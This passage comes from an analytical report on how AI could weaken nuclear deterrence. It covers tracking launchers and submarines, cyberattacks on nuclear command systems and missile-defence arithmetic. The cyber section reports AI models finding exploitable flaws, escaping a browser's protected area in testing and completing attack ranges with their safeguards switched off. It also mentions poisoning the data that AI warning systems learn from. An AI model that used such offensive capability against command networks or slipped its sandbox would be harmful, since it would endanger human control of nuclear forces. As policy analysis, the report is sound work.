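The weaker side can also use AI to hide its forces. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may increase uncertainty in war rather than reduce it, because a state can use it to plan deceptions that exploit the other side's software. Researchers have already hidden cars from aerial recognition software by putting printed patterns on or around them. Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to produce fake radio traffic that is hard to tell from real traffic, and think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

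However, fooling software is easiest for someone who can test tricks against it, and a weaker state would seldom have a copy of the leader's software. The leader could also train its systems on every trick it had seen. Physical measures such as netting, tunnels and dummy trucks depend less on knowing how the software works. Lalwani added that in a crisis the state hiding its launchers could attack the satellites and move the launchers through the gaps in coverage.

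All these measures depend on the launchers being out on the roads. According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons in peacetime, where an attacker can target them as it would silos. They become hard to find only after an alert. Fetter and Sankaran worry that an attacker whose satellites spot launchers preparing to leave could be tempted to strike before they scatter.

A small country has less room to scatter its nuclear forces. Lieber and Press mapped how well American sensors could cover North Korea's road network, but Ludvik notes that they conceded in a footnote that the result did not apply to countries as big as Russia and China.

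### Submarines

A missile submarine on patrol is much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and radio waves, so navies rely on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far through water, and ocean conditions distort it. The sea is also noisy and getting noisier as shipping increases, while builders keep making submarines quieter. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines sometimes collide underwater because they are so hard to detect.

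AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of microphones and from underwater drones, and by learning to subtract background noise. The sensors would first have to be in the right places. Today's drones have limited endurance and cannot send messages far without revealing themselves, and the weaker state could sabotage sensors near its own coast.

A moving submarine also raises waves on the surface, which a radar satellite might see. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a fast submarine near the surface raises waves 10 to 20 centimetres high. To detect them, the radar must focus on a small patch of sea, so its operators would already have to know where the submarine was. When the radar scans wide areas, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 km/h) at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves, so better software would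 not help the radar find it this way.

Seawater also limits detection by laser. Blue-green light penetrates it better than other colours, so an aircraft could in principle shine a blue-green laser down and look for the reflection from a hull. But each metre of water removes a share of the light. If very clear water removes 3 per cent per metre, light travelling 100 metres down and back keeps about one part in 440 of its strength, even if the hull reflects all of it. In murkier water that removes 10 per cent per metre, less than a billionth is left. Magnetic detectors, which sense a steel hull, work only at short range because the hull's magnetic disturbance fades with roughly the cube of the distance.

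Any of these methods might briefly detect a submarine, but a first strike needs a continuous track. An hour after a sighting, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in about 270 km² of sea, compared with 11,300 km² of land for a much faster truck. After a day, the area is 155,000 km², larger than Greece. A navy that detected each enemy submarine once a day would learn a lot about their habits but still couldn't destroy them all at a chosen moment.

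Navies usually track a submarine continuously by picking it up near its port and following it. According to the Belfer Center summary, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who think the Soviet navy was slow to adapt between the 1960s and the 1980s. He stresses that the American advantage was never great enough for a splendid first strike.

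The episode shows that submarines can lose their protection for years at a time, possibly without their owner knowing. It is weaker evidence about today's submarines because, as Ludvik notes, secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on evidence about Soviet submarines.

The weaker side can also take countermeasures at sea. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home and protect them there with their own underwater sensors, and decoys can play recordings of a submarine's noise. The physicist Tom Stefanick, whom Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 years.

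Having few submarines at sea may be a greater problem for a weaker state. Most countries keep only a fraction of their missile submarines on patrol, and those in port are easy targets. If a state has one or two on patrol, the leader has only one or two to follow. Submarines also can't retaliate unless they carry nuclear weapons on patrol. Kristensen and colleagues (2026) report that American officials have privately suggested that Chinese submarines on patrol might carry nuclear-armed missiles, but stress how uncertain this is.

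### China's fears and its new forces

Chinese military researchers fear that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Chris Buckley of the *New York Times* reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and published the results on 23 November 2026, as recounted in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

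That would matter most for moving launchers, as in the example above, where a 90-second decision accounted for most of the time saved. It would matter much less for silos. An attacker planning a first strike chooses the time and can make the main decision weeks in advance, so only the choice of new targets has to be quick.

The 90-second figure is also a prediction by outsiders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions, but expected AI to influence those decisions indirectly, through the intelligence reports that inform them. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, attributes the doubts about missile survival to only some of China's military researchers.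 Military researchers in any country may also have reason to stress threats that justify more spending. Still, Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the *Times* that Beijing itself believes AI will make it much harder for its missiles to survive.

Even before modern AI, quantitative estimates cast doubt on whether a weaker side's nuclear forces would survive an attack. Simulated exchanges ending in 2010 led Wu to call China's retaliation far from assured. According to the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, an outline of a seminar by Wu, Beijing accepted this weak position because its leaders trusted the taboo against using nuclear weapons and put firm political control of their warheads ahead of the warheads' survival. Storing warheads away from missiles prevents an unauthorised launch but gives an attacker more time.

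CSIS's newer estimate is that no silos would survive today. It looks worse than Wu's because it covers only silos, which are the easiest targets, so we can't use it to estimate how many launchers or submarines would be left.

China's stockpile has more than doubled since 2019, when most of its warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Besides the silos, it has fielded new missiles launched from trucks and submarines. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) reports that it has also given some of its bombers a nuclear role again. In July 2026 it test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) counts this as China's third missile test in the Pacific, after one in the 1980s and another in 2024.

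Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, dates China's decision on the scale of its new force to President Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. AI may have strengthened that decision, but the buildup should not be treated as a response to it. Zhang agrees with Defense Priorities that the main purpose was to secure a second strike, so that China could retaliate despite American counterforce weapons and missile defences. Beijing had designed its earlier force to threaten Soviet cities, and found it inadequate once the United States became its main adversary. Some officials and analysts in Washington suspect that China wants parity with the United States or a force for coercing its neighbours. A larger, better protected force would also serve those aims, so the silos alone do not show which purpose China has.

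### A strike that must work everywhere at once

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make a disarming strike attractive, mainly because the attacker would have to destroy silos, launchers and submarines at roughly the same time and could never practise doing so.

Invented figures can illustrate how hard this is. They are based on the assumptions that the weaker state is on alert and that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'.

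| Target | Number | Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos, with three warheads aimed at each | 320 | 99.9% | 73% |
| Launchers on the road | 50 | 99% | 61% |
| Submarines at sea | 3 | 95% | 86% |
| Everything | 373 | | 38% |

Although the attacker is very likely to destroy any given target, it has a 62 per cent chance of leaving at least one intact. By the break-even formula, the prize would have to be worth about 1.6 times the damage from retaliation to justify a disarming strike.

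The result depends heavily on the weaker state being on alert. If the same attack came without warning, with all 50 launchers in garrison and no submarine at sea, three warheads for each launcher would raise the chance of complete success to 69 per cent. A prize worth less than half the damage the attacker risked could then justify the attack. A state that keeps all its warheads in storage, as SIPRI lists North Korea as doing, is even more vulnerable.

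The leader does not have to destroy every nuclear weapon if its interceptors can stop the few missiles that survive, or if its president thinks war is coming anyway and wants only to limit the damage. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument therefore applies much better to Russia, or an alerted China, than to a small nuclear state caught by surprise.

An attacker can partly rehearse in peacetime by tracking launchers and submarines for years and checking its software's predictions against later evidence, and the weaker side might never notice. But it cannot observe the countermeasures that the weaker side saves for war. Fetter and Sankaran think that a state may never use its full set of countermeasures in a peacetime exercise, and that there would be no time to learn them in the run-up to a nuclear war. The weaker side could also behave predictably in exercises to make the software look better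 than it is.

The number of tests also limits how confident an attacker can be in its software. If the software located launchers in 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker facing 50 launchers would have a 39 per cent chance of missing at least one. To be equally confident that this chance was no more than about 5 per cent, the attacker would need some 3,000 tests without a failure, under conditions that resemble war.

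A surprise attack in peacetime would avoid much of this difficulty, because the weaker side's forces would still be behaving as the attacker had observed. But the temptation to strike first is strongest in a crisis, when the weaker side scatters its launchers, sends more submarines to sea and uses its untested tricks. A weaker state benefits a good deal from going on alert quickly, as long as it can do so without convincing the stronger state that it is about to strike.

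The sceptics have some historical support. Ludvik notes that great powers have considered disarming small nuclear states in several crises but have never done it, even when the smaller arsenal was probably vulnerable. He attributes this mainly to fear of conventional war, but also to alliances, norms and geography, so uncertainty about the strike may not have been what held them back.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1980s, although a secret American study from 1983, cited by Pimpale, found that the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos under generous assumptions. American leaders had little to gain from starting a war, so their restraint is limited evidence of what they would have done if they had thought a Soviet attack was imminent.

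Uncertainty also deters only if the decision-maker feels uncertain. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and said he expected the president to doubt the claim. Shanahan is less confident of that and warns that people under stress and short of time tend to trust machines too much, and that AI may give leaders false confidence in their own knowledge.

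## Cyber operations against nuclear command, control and communications

A nuclear force that survives a first strike still can't retaliate without an order. The chance c that a valid order reaches the surviving weapons depends on NC3, and an attacker can lower c without destroying any missiles. Most of what outsiders know about NC3 concerns the American system. Weaker states need systems that do the same jobs, usually with fewer satellites, aircraft and command posts.

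American planners want nuclear weapons always to work when the president orders it and never to work otherwise. These aims conflict because each safeguard against an unauthorised launch can also cause a genuine order to fail.

### From warning to launch

In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) imagines a Russian first strike and follows the American response step by step, beginning with sensors. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, and ground radars then track the missile. The United States wants evidence from independent kinds of sensor before it trusts a warning. It may have only 15 to 30 minutes even if the missiles come from another continent.

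An attacker that blinded a state's early-warning sensors would delay or prevent warning of a nuclear strike. That would cripple a plan to launch on warning, but a state that intends to wait for the first warheads to land doesn't need satellites to know it is under attack. Planting a false warning would be riskier for the attacker, since the victim might respond by launching.

Officers then assess the data in a series of conferences that link the military commands and, if the danger looks real, the president. In 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a nuclear war training tape into the live warning system at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. The staff discovered the error before the alarm reached the next level of conference. Interference at this step would mostly make staff doubt the warnings. After several false alarms, they might hesitate over a true one, and 15 minutes'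 warning would leave little time to hesitate.

Only the president can order an American launch. A military aide carries a briefcase with the war plans, and the president proves his or her identity with codes on a card. An attacker could try to cut the leader off from advisers or mislead them all. Shanahan warns that during a crisis a rival could use forged audio or video that shows political or military leaders saying things they never said. If the attacker kills or isolates the leader, the country cannot retaliate unless somebody else has the authority to order it.

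The Pentagon's command centre turns a launch decision into a short coded message and sends it by several routes at once, including satellites, ordinary radio, and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. An attacker could stop retaliation by blocking or garbling the real message, without having to forge one. Even a force that plans to ride out an attack before retaliating still has to receive the order.

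At least two people have to act together to launch, and most American weapons also have electronic locks. The details are secret, but Hays reports that the unlocking codes probably travel with the launch order. If so, a crew that never receives the order can't use its weapon.

A cyber operation that only delays the launch order can also lower s, the share of weapons that survive, because the attacker can keep hunting for launchers during the outage. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) point out in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that a blinded enemy would eventually recover and would rush to restore its ability to launch. They infer that an attacker would blind it only as part of a strike on the weapons themselves. If the attacker then found and destroyed 10 per cent of the remaining launchers every hour (an invented rate), a 12-hour outage would leave 28 per cent of those that survived the initial strike,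 and a 24-hour outage 8 per cent.

American planners may have considered such an attack during the Cold War. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents that allegedly described a secret American programme called Canopy Wing. Its aims included blocking Soviet communications immediately before an attack to make a counterattack impossible, and using computer-simulated voices to send false orders to Soviet submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay caution that the details remain sketchy.

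### What AI has changed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one test it combined four flaws to escape a browser's protected area and gain greater control of the computer, a task Anthropic thought would have taken experts weeks. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model succeeded in writing working exploits 72.4 per cent of the time during testing.

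Those figures come from the company that made the model. The British government's AI Security Institute runs its own tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April, Mythos completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The best earlier model had averaged 16 steps. By May, a newer version of Mythos had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and become the first model to complete a range that simulates an industrial control system.

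The institute then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no intentional way in. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The table also includes times and costs from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI makes all three models.

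| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to last much longer. But the conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

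The institute also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 8 months, and that by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. IAPS put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones in the spring of 2026. If both figures hold, American models can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as Chinese models can.

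In a cyber operation, attackers have to find flaws, choose targets, get in, move through the network and stay hidden. A guest in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* recalls concluding in 2019 and 2020 that AI could in theory help with each of these steps, and thinks Mythos has strengthened that conclusion considerably.

### Why NC3 is harder to attack than a company network

AI can search for flaws only in software that its operators can read or reach. Much of the software in the published tests is ordinary and widely used, but a nuclear command system may be secret, purpose-built and cut off from outside networks. An attacker would first have to steal a copy or find a way in, which may take spies, bribed insiders or tampered equipment rather than a better model.

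Age alone gives a command system little protection. SOFX's *Anthropic Mythos problem simply explained* reports that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, and a 16-year-old one in a common video tool. Both programs are public, so the model could study them at length. An obscure old command system is harder to study, but its owners may leave its flaws in place for longer. In a survey cited by IAPS, only 15 per cent of organisations that run industrial equipment repaired its software at least monthly. Replacing analogue parts with digital ones makes a command system faster, but Hays warns that it also opens new ways to attack the system.

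An attacker would also have to disable many systems at about the same time. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. A weaker state probably has fewer, so an attacker would have less to learn and disable.

As with software that hunts for missile launchers, a short run of successes proves little. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and a real attacker would face a live network with trained staff. Lindsay (2019), writing seven years before Mythos, said that the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and controlling it covertly "cannot be overstated". AI has since made some of the work much cheaper, but attackers still need access.

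Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that models like Mythos can find thousands of flaws across military networks, including command systems, and that armed forces will have to learn to keep operating with intruders inside their networks. This is plausible for the ordinary computers that support a nuclear force, such as those that handle maintenance and supplies. The argument is weaker for the systems that carry launch orders, because the published tests simulate companies and industrial plants.

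AI inside a state's own command system gives an attacker another target to corrupt. Hays's scenario includes attempts to poison the data AI systems learn from. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe Pathfinder, an American tool that combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD. Missile warning systems have long used simpler programs that follow fixed rules. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects that AI could also help staff process and verify warnings. This benefit depends on whether staff still have an independent way to check the software's output.

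New nuclear states are probably easier targets than the United States. Gartzke and Lindsay mention North Korea, and cite Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, as proof that Washington is willing to break into sensitive nuclear facilities. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If AI cuts that cost sharply, the state that leads in AI could afford to attempt similar attacks on many more parts of a rival's nuclear forces.

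### North Korea and "left of launch"

In missile defence, "left of launch" means action taken before a missile takes off, because earlier events are on the left of a timeline. In March 2017 the *New York Times* reporters David Sanger and William Broad revealed that President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme to sabotage test launches in their first seconds.

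Many tests did fail over the next few years. The Musudan, a missile meant to reach American bases on Guam, failed in seven of its eight tests in 2016. But the United States has not publicly taken credit for any failure, and a simpler explanation is that the Musudan was a new and hurried design. North Korea's older missiles mostly flew well over the same period, and a campaign that could spoil any launch should have spoiled those too. In 2017 North Korea successfully tested two types of intercontinental missile.

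If the sabotage worked at all, it only delayed North Korea's missile programme. Blocking retaliation in wartime would be harder in some ways, because an attacker would have to stop every surviving launcher on the first attempt. With a test site, it can study the target for weeks and try again after each failure. The newspaper report also gave North Korean engineers a reason to search their missiles and suppliers for tampering.

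### An advantage that works only in secret

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that cyber operations are much better for winning a war than for threatening one, because secret access to a computer network loses most of its value once the victim learns of it. Within weeks of Stuxnet's discovery, for example, engineers repaired the flaws it exploited. By contrast, a state can show its nuclear weapons to rivals without making them much less dangerous, as the Soviet Union did when it paraded missiles through Red Square.

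An invented example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the leader would gain 10 by seizing a disputed territory and lose 100 if retaliation landed, and both sides are certain the weaker state would order it. The weaker state thinks its order would get through nine times in ten. It assumes the leader faces an expected loss of 90 and will back down, so it stands firm. But the leader has secretly broken into the command network and thinks the order would get through only one time in twenty. Its expected loss is therefore 5, less than the 10 it would gain, so it presses on.

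If the leader could prove that it had breached the weaker state's network, the weaker state might make concessions. But the proof would also help the weaker state repair the network, and the leader's expected loss would return to 90. The weaker state may also have found and closed the breach without the leader knowing. The leader would then face an expected loss of 90 while believing it to be 5.

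Gartzke and Lindsay think a state that doesn't know its deterrent has failed is more dangerous than one that discovers an attack on its NC3. Analysts have usually worried more about the state that discovers the attack, because it might launch in panic before it loses the ability to. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but think the discovery might also persuade a government to compromise, because it would learn that it was weaker than it had thought.

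Gartzke and Lindsay deduce their argument from theory. According to *Cyber operations and nuclear stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, far too much writing on the subject relies on guesses about both cyber capabilities and how leaders would react to them. Wargames offer some evidence. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports on games with 580 players. Fear about weaknesses in their own NC3 gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Players who had a way into the enemy's NC3 became overconfident and more willing to attack its nuclear forces. That partly supports Gartzke and Lindsay, although players in a game don't face the real consequences of their decisions.

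Their argument assumes that ways into a network are scarce, so a state that reveals one loses something hard to replace. AI could weaken that assumption. IAPS suggests that a state with enough computing power could find new flaws on demand instead of hoarding a few. Such a leader could reveal one way in, let the rival close it, and leave the rival to wonder how many others remained. The threat would then work without complete secrecy, and the weaker side would have good reason to doubt its deterrent even if it was otherwise sound. This applies only where AI can reach the systems, so it would affect ordinary military networks well before isolated ones.

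### Entanglement

A leading state can also threaten a rival's NC3 without meaning to. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment studied systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Hays gives an American example, the AEHF communication satellites, which are certified to carry nuclear orders but mostly carry conventional traffic. In a conventional war, an enemy would have strong reasons to attack such satellites or ground-based radars and networks.

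The victim might mistake the attack for the start of a disarming strike. Acton calls this misinterpreted warning. Or it might believe that no nuclear strike was coming yet but fear soon losing the sensors it would need to limit the damage from one. Acton calls this the damage-limitation window, because the victim feels pressure to act before it closes. His main case is a Chinese or Russian attack on American early-warning systems, but the same reasoning applies to American attacks on theirs.

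Spying and sabotage start with the same intrusion, so an official who finds an intruder in a warning network can't easily tell whether it is there to watch or to switch the network off. It isn't always clear who sent the intruder either. CSIS expects AI to make intruders harder to identify, because code written by AI doesn't show the habits that investigators use to recognise particular hackers. A weaker state could therefore blame the AI leader for a third country's intrusion.

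Entanglement gives the weaker side some protection. If the leader fears that cutting its rival's military communications could provoke a nuclear launch, it may avoid attacking them even in a conventional war. But the same risk raises v, the chance that the leader suffers a nuclear attack without having tried to disarm anyone. Deterrence depends on the difference between w and v, so a state that could easily mistake an attack on its warning systems for the start of a first strike may gain less from entanglement than it seems.

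### The weaker side's countermeasures and their price

The most obvious countermeasure is to add channels for sending the launch order. If an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of blocking each channel and the channels fail independently, the order has a 49 per cent chance of getting through with three channels and a 74 per cent chance with six. Extra channels help much less if one flaw can disable them all, so it is worth mixing old and new technology, for example by including motorcycle couriers, who are slow but have no software to exploit.

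*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes a related safeguard, which is to limit how much of the force any one command post can reach. An intruder who took over one post could then disable or misuse only some of the weapons.

Redundancy is expensive. The United States awarded a $13 billion contract in 2024 to replace its flying command posts, and $2.8 billion for the first two satellites of a new system to carry nuclear orders. Small nuclear states can't afford that much protection. They have cheaper options, such as buried cables and radios that use no satellites, but those that depend on fixed sites can be bombed.

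A state can instead pre-delegate launch authority, which lets commanders launch if they lose contact with their leaders. The British prime minister writes letters of last resort to the captains of the missile submarines, with instructions to follow if they lose contact with Britain. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. Hays reports that, under secret procedures, the general aboard an American flying command post can direct nuclear operations if the ground centres stop working. North Korea passed a law in September 2022 that calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system.

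Pre-delegation makes it less useful for an enemy to kill a leader or cut communications with the forces, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war. If ten commanders had launch authority and each had a one in a thousand chance of misusing it in a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1 per cent. The weapons also have to be ready to fire, which conflicts with storing warheads separately from delivery systems. In the wargames described by Schneider and colleagues, players who worried about weaknesses in their NC3 were more inclined towards pre-delegation or automation. Cyber threats could therefore push a weaker state to accept a higher risk of accidents even if nobody attacks its network.

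The Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter on duty in 1985 so that it could retaliate even if an attack cut off its leaders. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The high command could switch the system on in a crisis. If a small crew in a deep bunker then lost contact with the leadership, and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version but kept people in the system. Russia's missile commander, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

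Perimeter treats a loss of communications as one of the conditions for launching, so an attacker gains much less by cutting them. It also reduces the pressure to launch on warning, because leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow can wait to see whether an alarm is real. But the system would be dangerous if its sensors failed during a crisis when communications were also down, and it is no help if the attacker can disable it too. The Soviet Union also kept it secret, and Gartzke and Lindsay stress that a secret weapon can't deter anyone. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) consider automated retaliation as a way to make nuclear threats more effective, which requires rivals to know about it.

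### Proposals to protect nuclear command systems

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan welcomes the agreement but stresses that it is not binding and does not address AI's indirect influence on such decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a former State Department arms-control expert likewise calls it only a starting point. The agreement also does not stop either side from using AI to attack the other's command system.

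Two participants in a long-running US-China dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University tried to fill that gap in September 2026. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises their proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants an agreed definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one side could tell the other that an intrusion was an accident.

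The hotline would help only if Chinese officials answered it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that they refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She adds that junior Chinese officers don't speak to Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. By mid-September neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

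The red lines would reduce the danger of a war that nobody ordered. They would do much less for a weaker state that fears a deliberate strike, since they still allow a human to order an AI-enabled attack on its NC3. A complete ban on intruding into each other's nuclear command systems would protect it better, but neither side could easily check that the other was obeying, because such intrusions are useful only while hidden. The AI leader would also give up more, because it has better tools.

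Fail-safe reviews avoid these problems because a state can carry them out alone. They are regular, independent checks of how a nuclear force might launch by accident, by mistake or without permission. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams calls for all nuclear states to hold new reviews that examine where AI has entered their systems. She argues that AI may have invalidated two assumptions behind older reviews: that systems behave largely as designed and that governments can test them adequately.

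A weaker state could extend such a review to cover whether a genuine order would get through after an attack. It could use its own AI models to search its code for flaws. An attacker would have to steal that code first, which partly makes up for the state's worse models. Fixing the flaws would take longer than finding them, because changes to nuclear command systems need thorough testing before anyone can trust them. A state that discovers a serious flaw during a crisis may therefore have to choose between a system it knows is faulty and an untested repair.

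## Missile defence against a small surviving arsenal

A missile that survives a first strike and receives its launch order still has to get past the leader's defences. Nearly all Russian missiles would get through in a full-scale war with the United States, because Russia has 1,796 deployed warheads and the United States has only 44 ground-based interceptors for intercontinental missiles. If the United States struck first, however, those interceptors would face only the missiles that the strike had missed.

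In the earlier example of a strike on 373 targets, the attacker had a 38 per cent chance of destroying everything, and about one weapon survived on average. Suppose each survivor launched one warhead and the leader's defences stopped nine in ten. The chance that nothing landed would rise to 91 per cent. By the break-even formula, the prize would have to be worth only about a tenth of the damage from retaliation, down from 1.6 times that damage. A surviving submarine would launch many warheads, so the real improvement would be smaller, but a defence that could never stop a full attack can still make a first strike more tempting.

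### The arithmetic of leakage

Suppose that each interceptor has a chance k of destroying the warhead it aims at, and that the defender fires m interceptors at each warhead. If the interceptors succeed or fail independently, a warhead leaks through with chance

(1 − k)^m

If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target (k = 0.5) and the defender fires four at each warhead (m = 4), one warhead in 16 gets through on average. In an attack with 50 warheads, about three would land, and the defender would have only a 4 per cent chance of stopping them all. A 90 per cent chance would require nine interceptors per warhead, or 450 in total. The table shows how the same 450 interceptors would do against forces of other sizes.

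| Surviving warheads | Interceptors per warhead | Share that get through | Average number that land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 50% | 225 |
| 150 | 3 | 12.5% | 19 |
| 90 | 5 | 3% | 3 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.2% | 0.1 |

Cutting the surviving force from 150 warheads to 50 reduces the number that land about 190-fold. In the arriving-warheads formula, an attacker that lowers the survival share s also lowers the penetration share q, because it has more interceptors for each remaining warhead. Conversely, a weaker state that saves a few dozen more warheads raises both shares.

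Interceptors, like warheads, can all fail for the same reason. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives two examples, a design flaw and an inability to tell the warhead from a decoy. A 10 per cent chance of such a shared failure would cut the 450 interceptors' chance of stopping all 50 warheads from 91 per cent to 82 per cent, and adding more interceptors could not raise it above 90 per cent.

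### From launch to impact

An intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes, the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes in the midcourse phase, and falls through the atmosphere in the last minute or less. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the only system deployed to protect the whole continental United States, is designed to hit warheads in space.

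Early-warning satellites detect a launch within about a minute. The exhaust is so bright that AI can add little, except perhaps by identifying the type of missile sooner.

Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland then track the missile and whatever it releases. AI could combine measurements from many sensors into steadier tracks, but it can't replace measurements the sensors never made. A one-megaton warhead exploded 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and radars would struggle to follow anything behind it. In Pentagon research from 1963, much thinner and smaller clouds caused tracking errors averaging 4 kilometres. The physicists think North Korea could use this method.

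Next the defender has to work out which objects are warheads, a task called discrimination. The warhead travels with the spent final rocket stage, scraps of insulation and any decoys. Space has no air to slow the lighter objects, so everything follows the same path. Discrimination is the hardest step, and probably the one AI could improve most.

Commanders and their computers then assign interceptors to targets. Firing nine at once at each of 50 warheads uses all 450. Firing three at each, checking the result, and firing six more only at the warheads still flying would use an average of 3.75 per warhead, or about 190 in total. This method, called shoot-look-shoot, requires sensors that can confirm a kill. GMD has never tested it, and the physicists doubt that its sensors could reliably confirm kills. AI might help to interpret the flash of an impact, and it could plan many engagements within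 seconds. Golden Dome, the new American missile defence programme, has begun with the software for this step. Its first large-scale tests checked command systems and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle about 1.4 metres long, which steers into the warhead's path and destroys it by collision. Its infrared sensor detects the warhead and any nearby objects about a minute before impact, but sees them only as points of light until the last few seconds. Better software could help the kill vehicle choose its target and aim, but can't add thrust or correct faulty manufacturing. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the system, made seven major attempts to fix the kill vehicle in 15 years.

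### Decoys

A decoy can be as simple as a balloon made of metal-coated plastic film, and the attacker can disguise the warhead as a decoy by putting it inside a balloon too. The atmosphere strips away light decoys only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

If each of the 50 warheads came with ten decoys that looked just like it, the defender would have to shoot at 550 objects. It would then need 4,950 interceptors for a 90 per cent chance of stopping every warhead. The table compares ways of reducing that number.

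| Defender's improvement | Objects to shoot at | Interceptors per object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | 9 | 4,950 |
| Each interceptor's chance of a kill rises from 50% to 90% | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Software rules out nine decoys in ten | 100 | 9 | 900 |
| Both | 100 | 3 | 300 |

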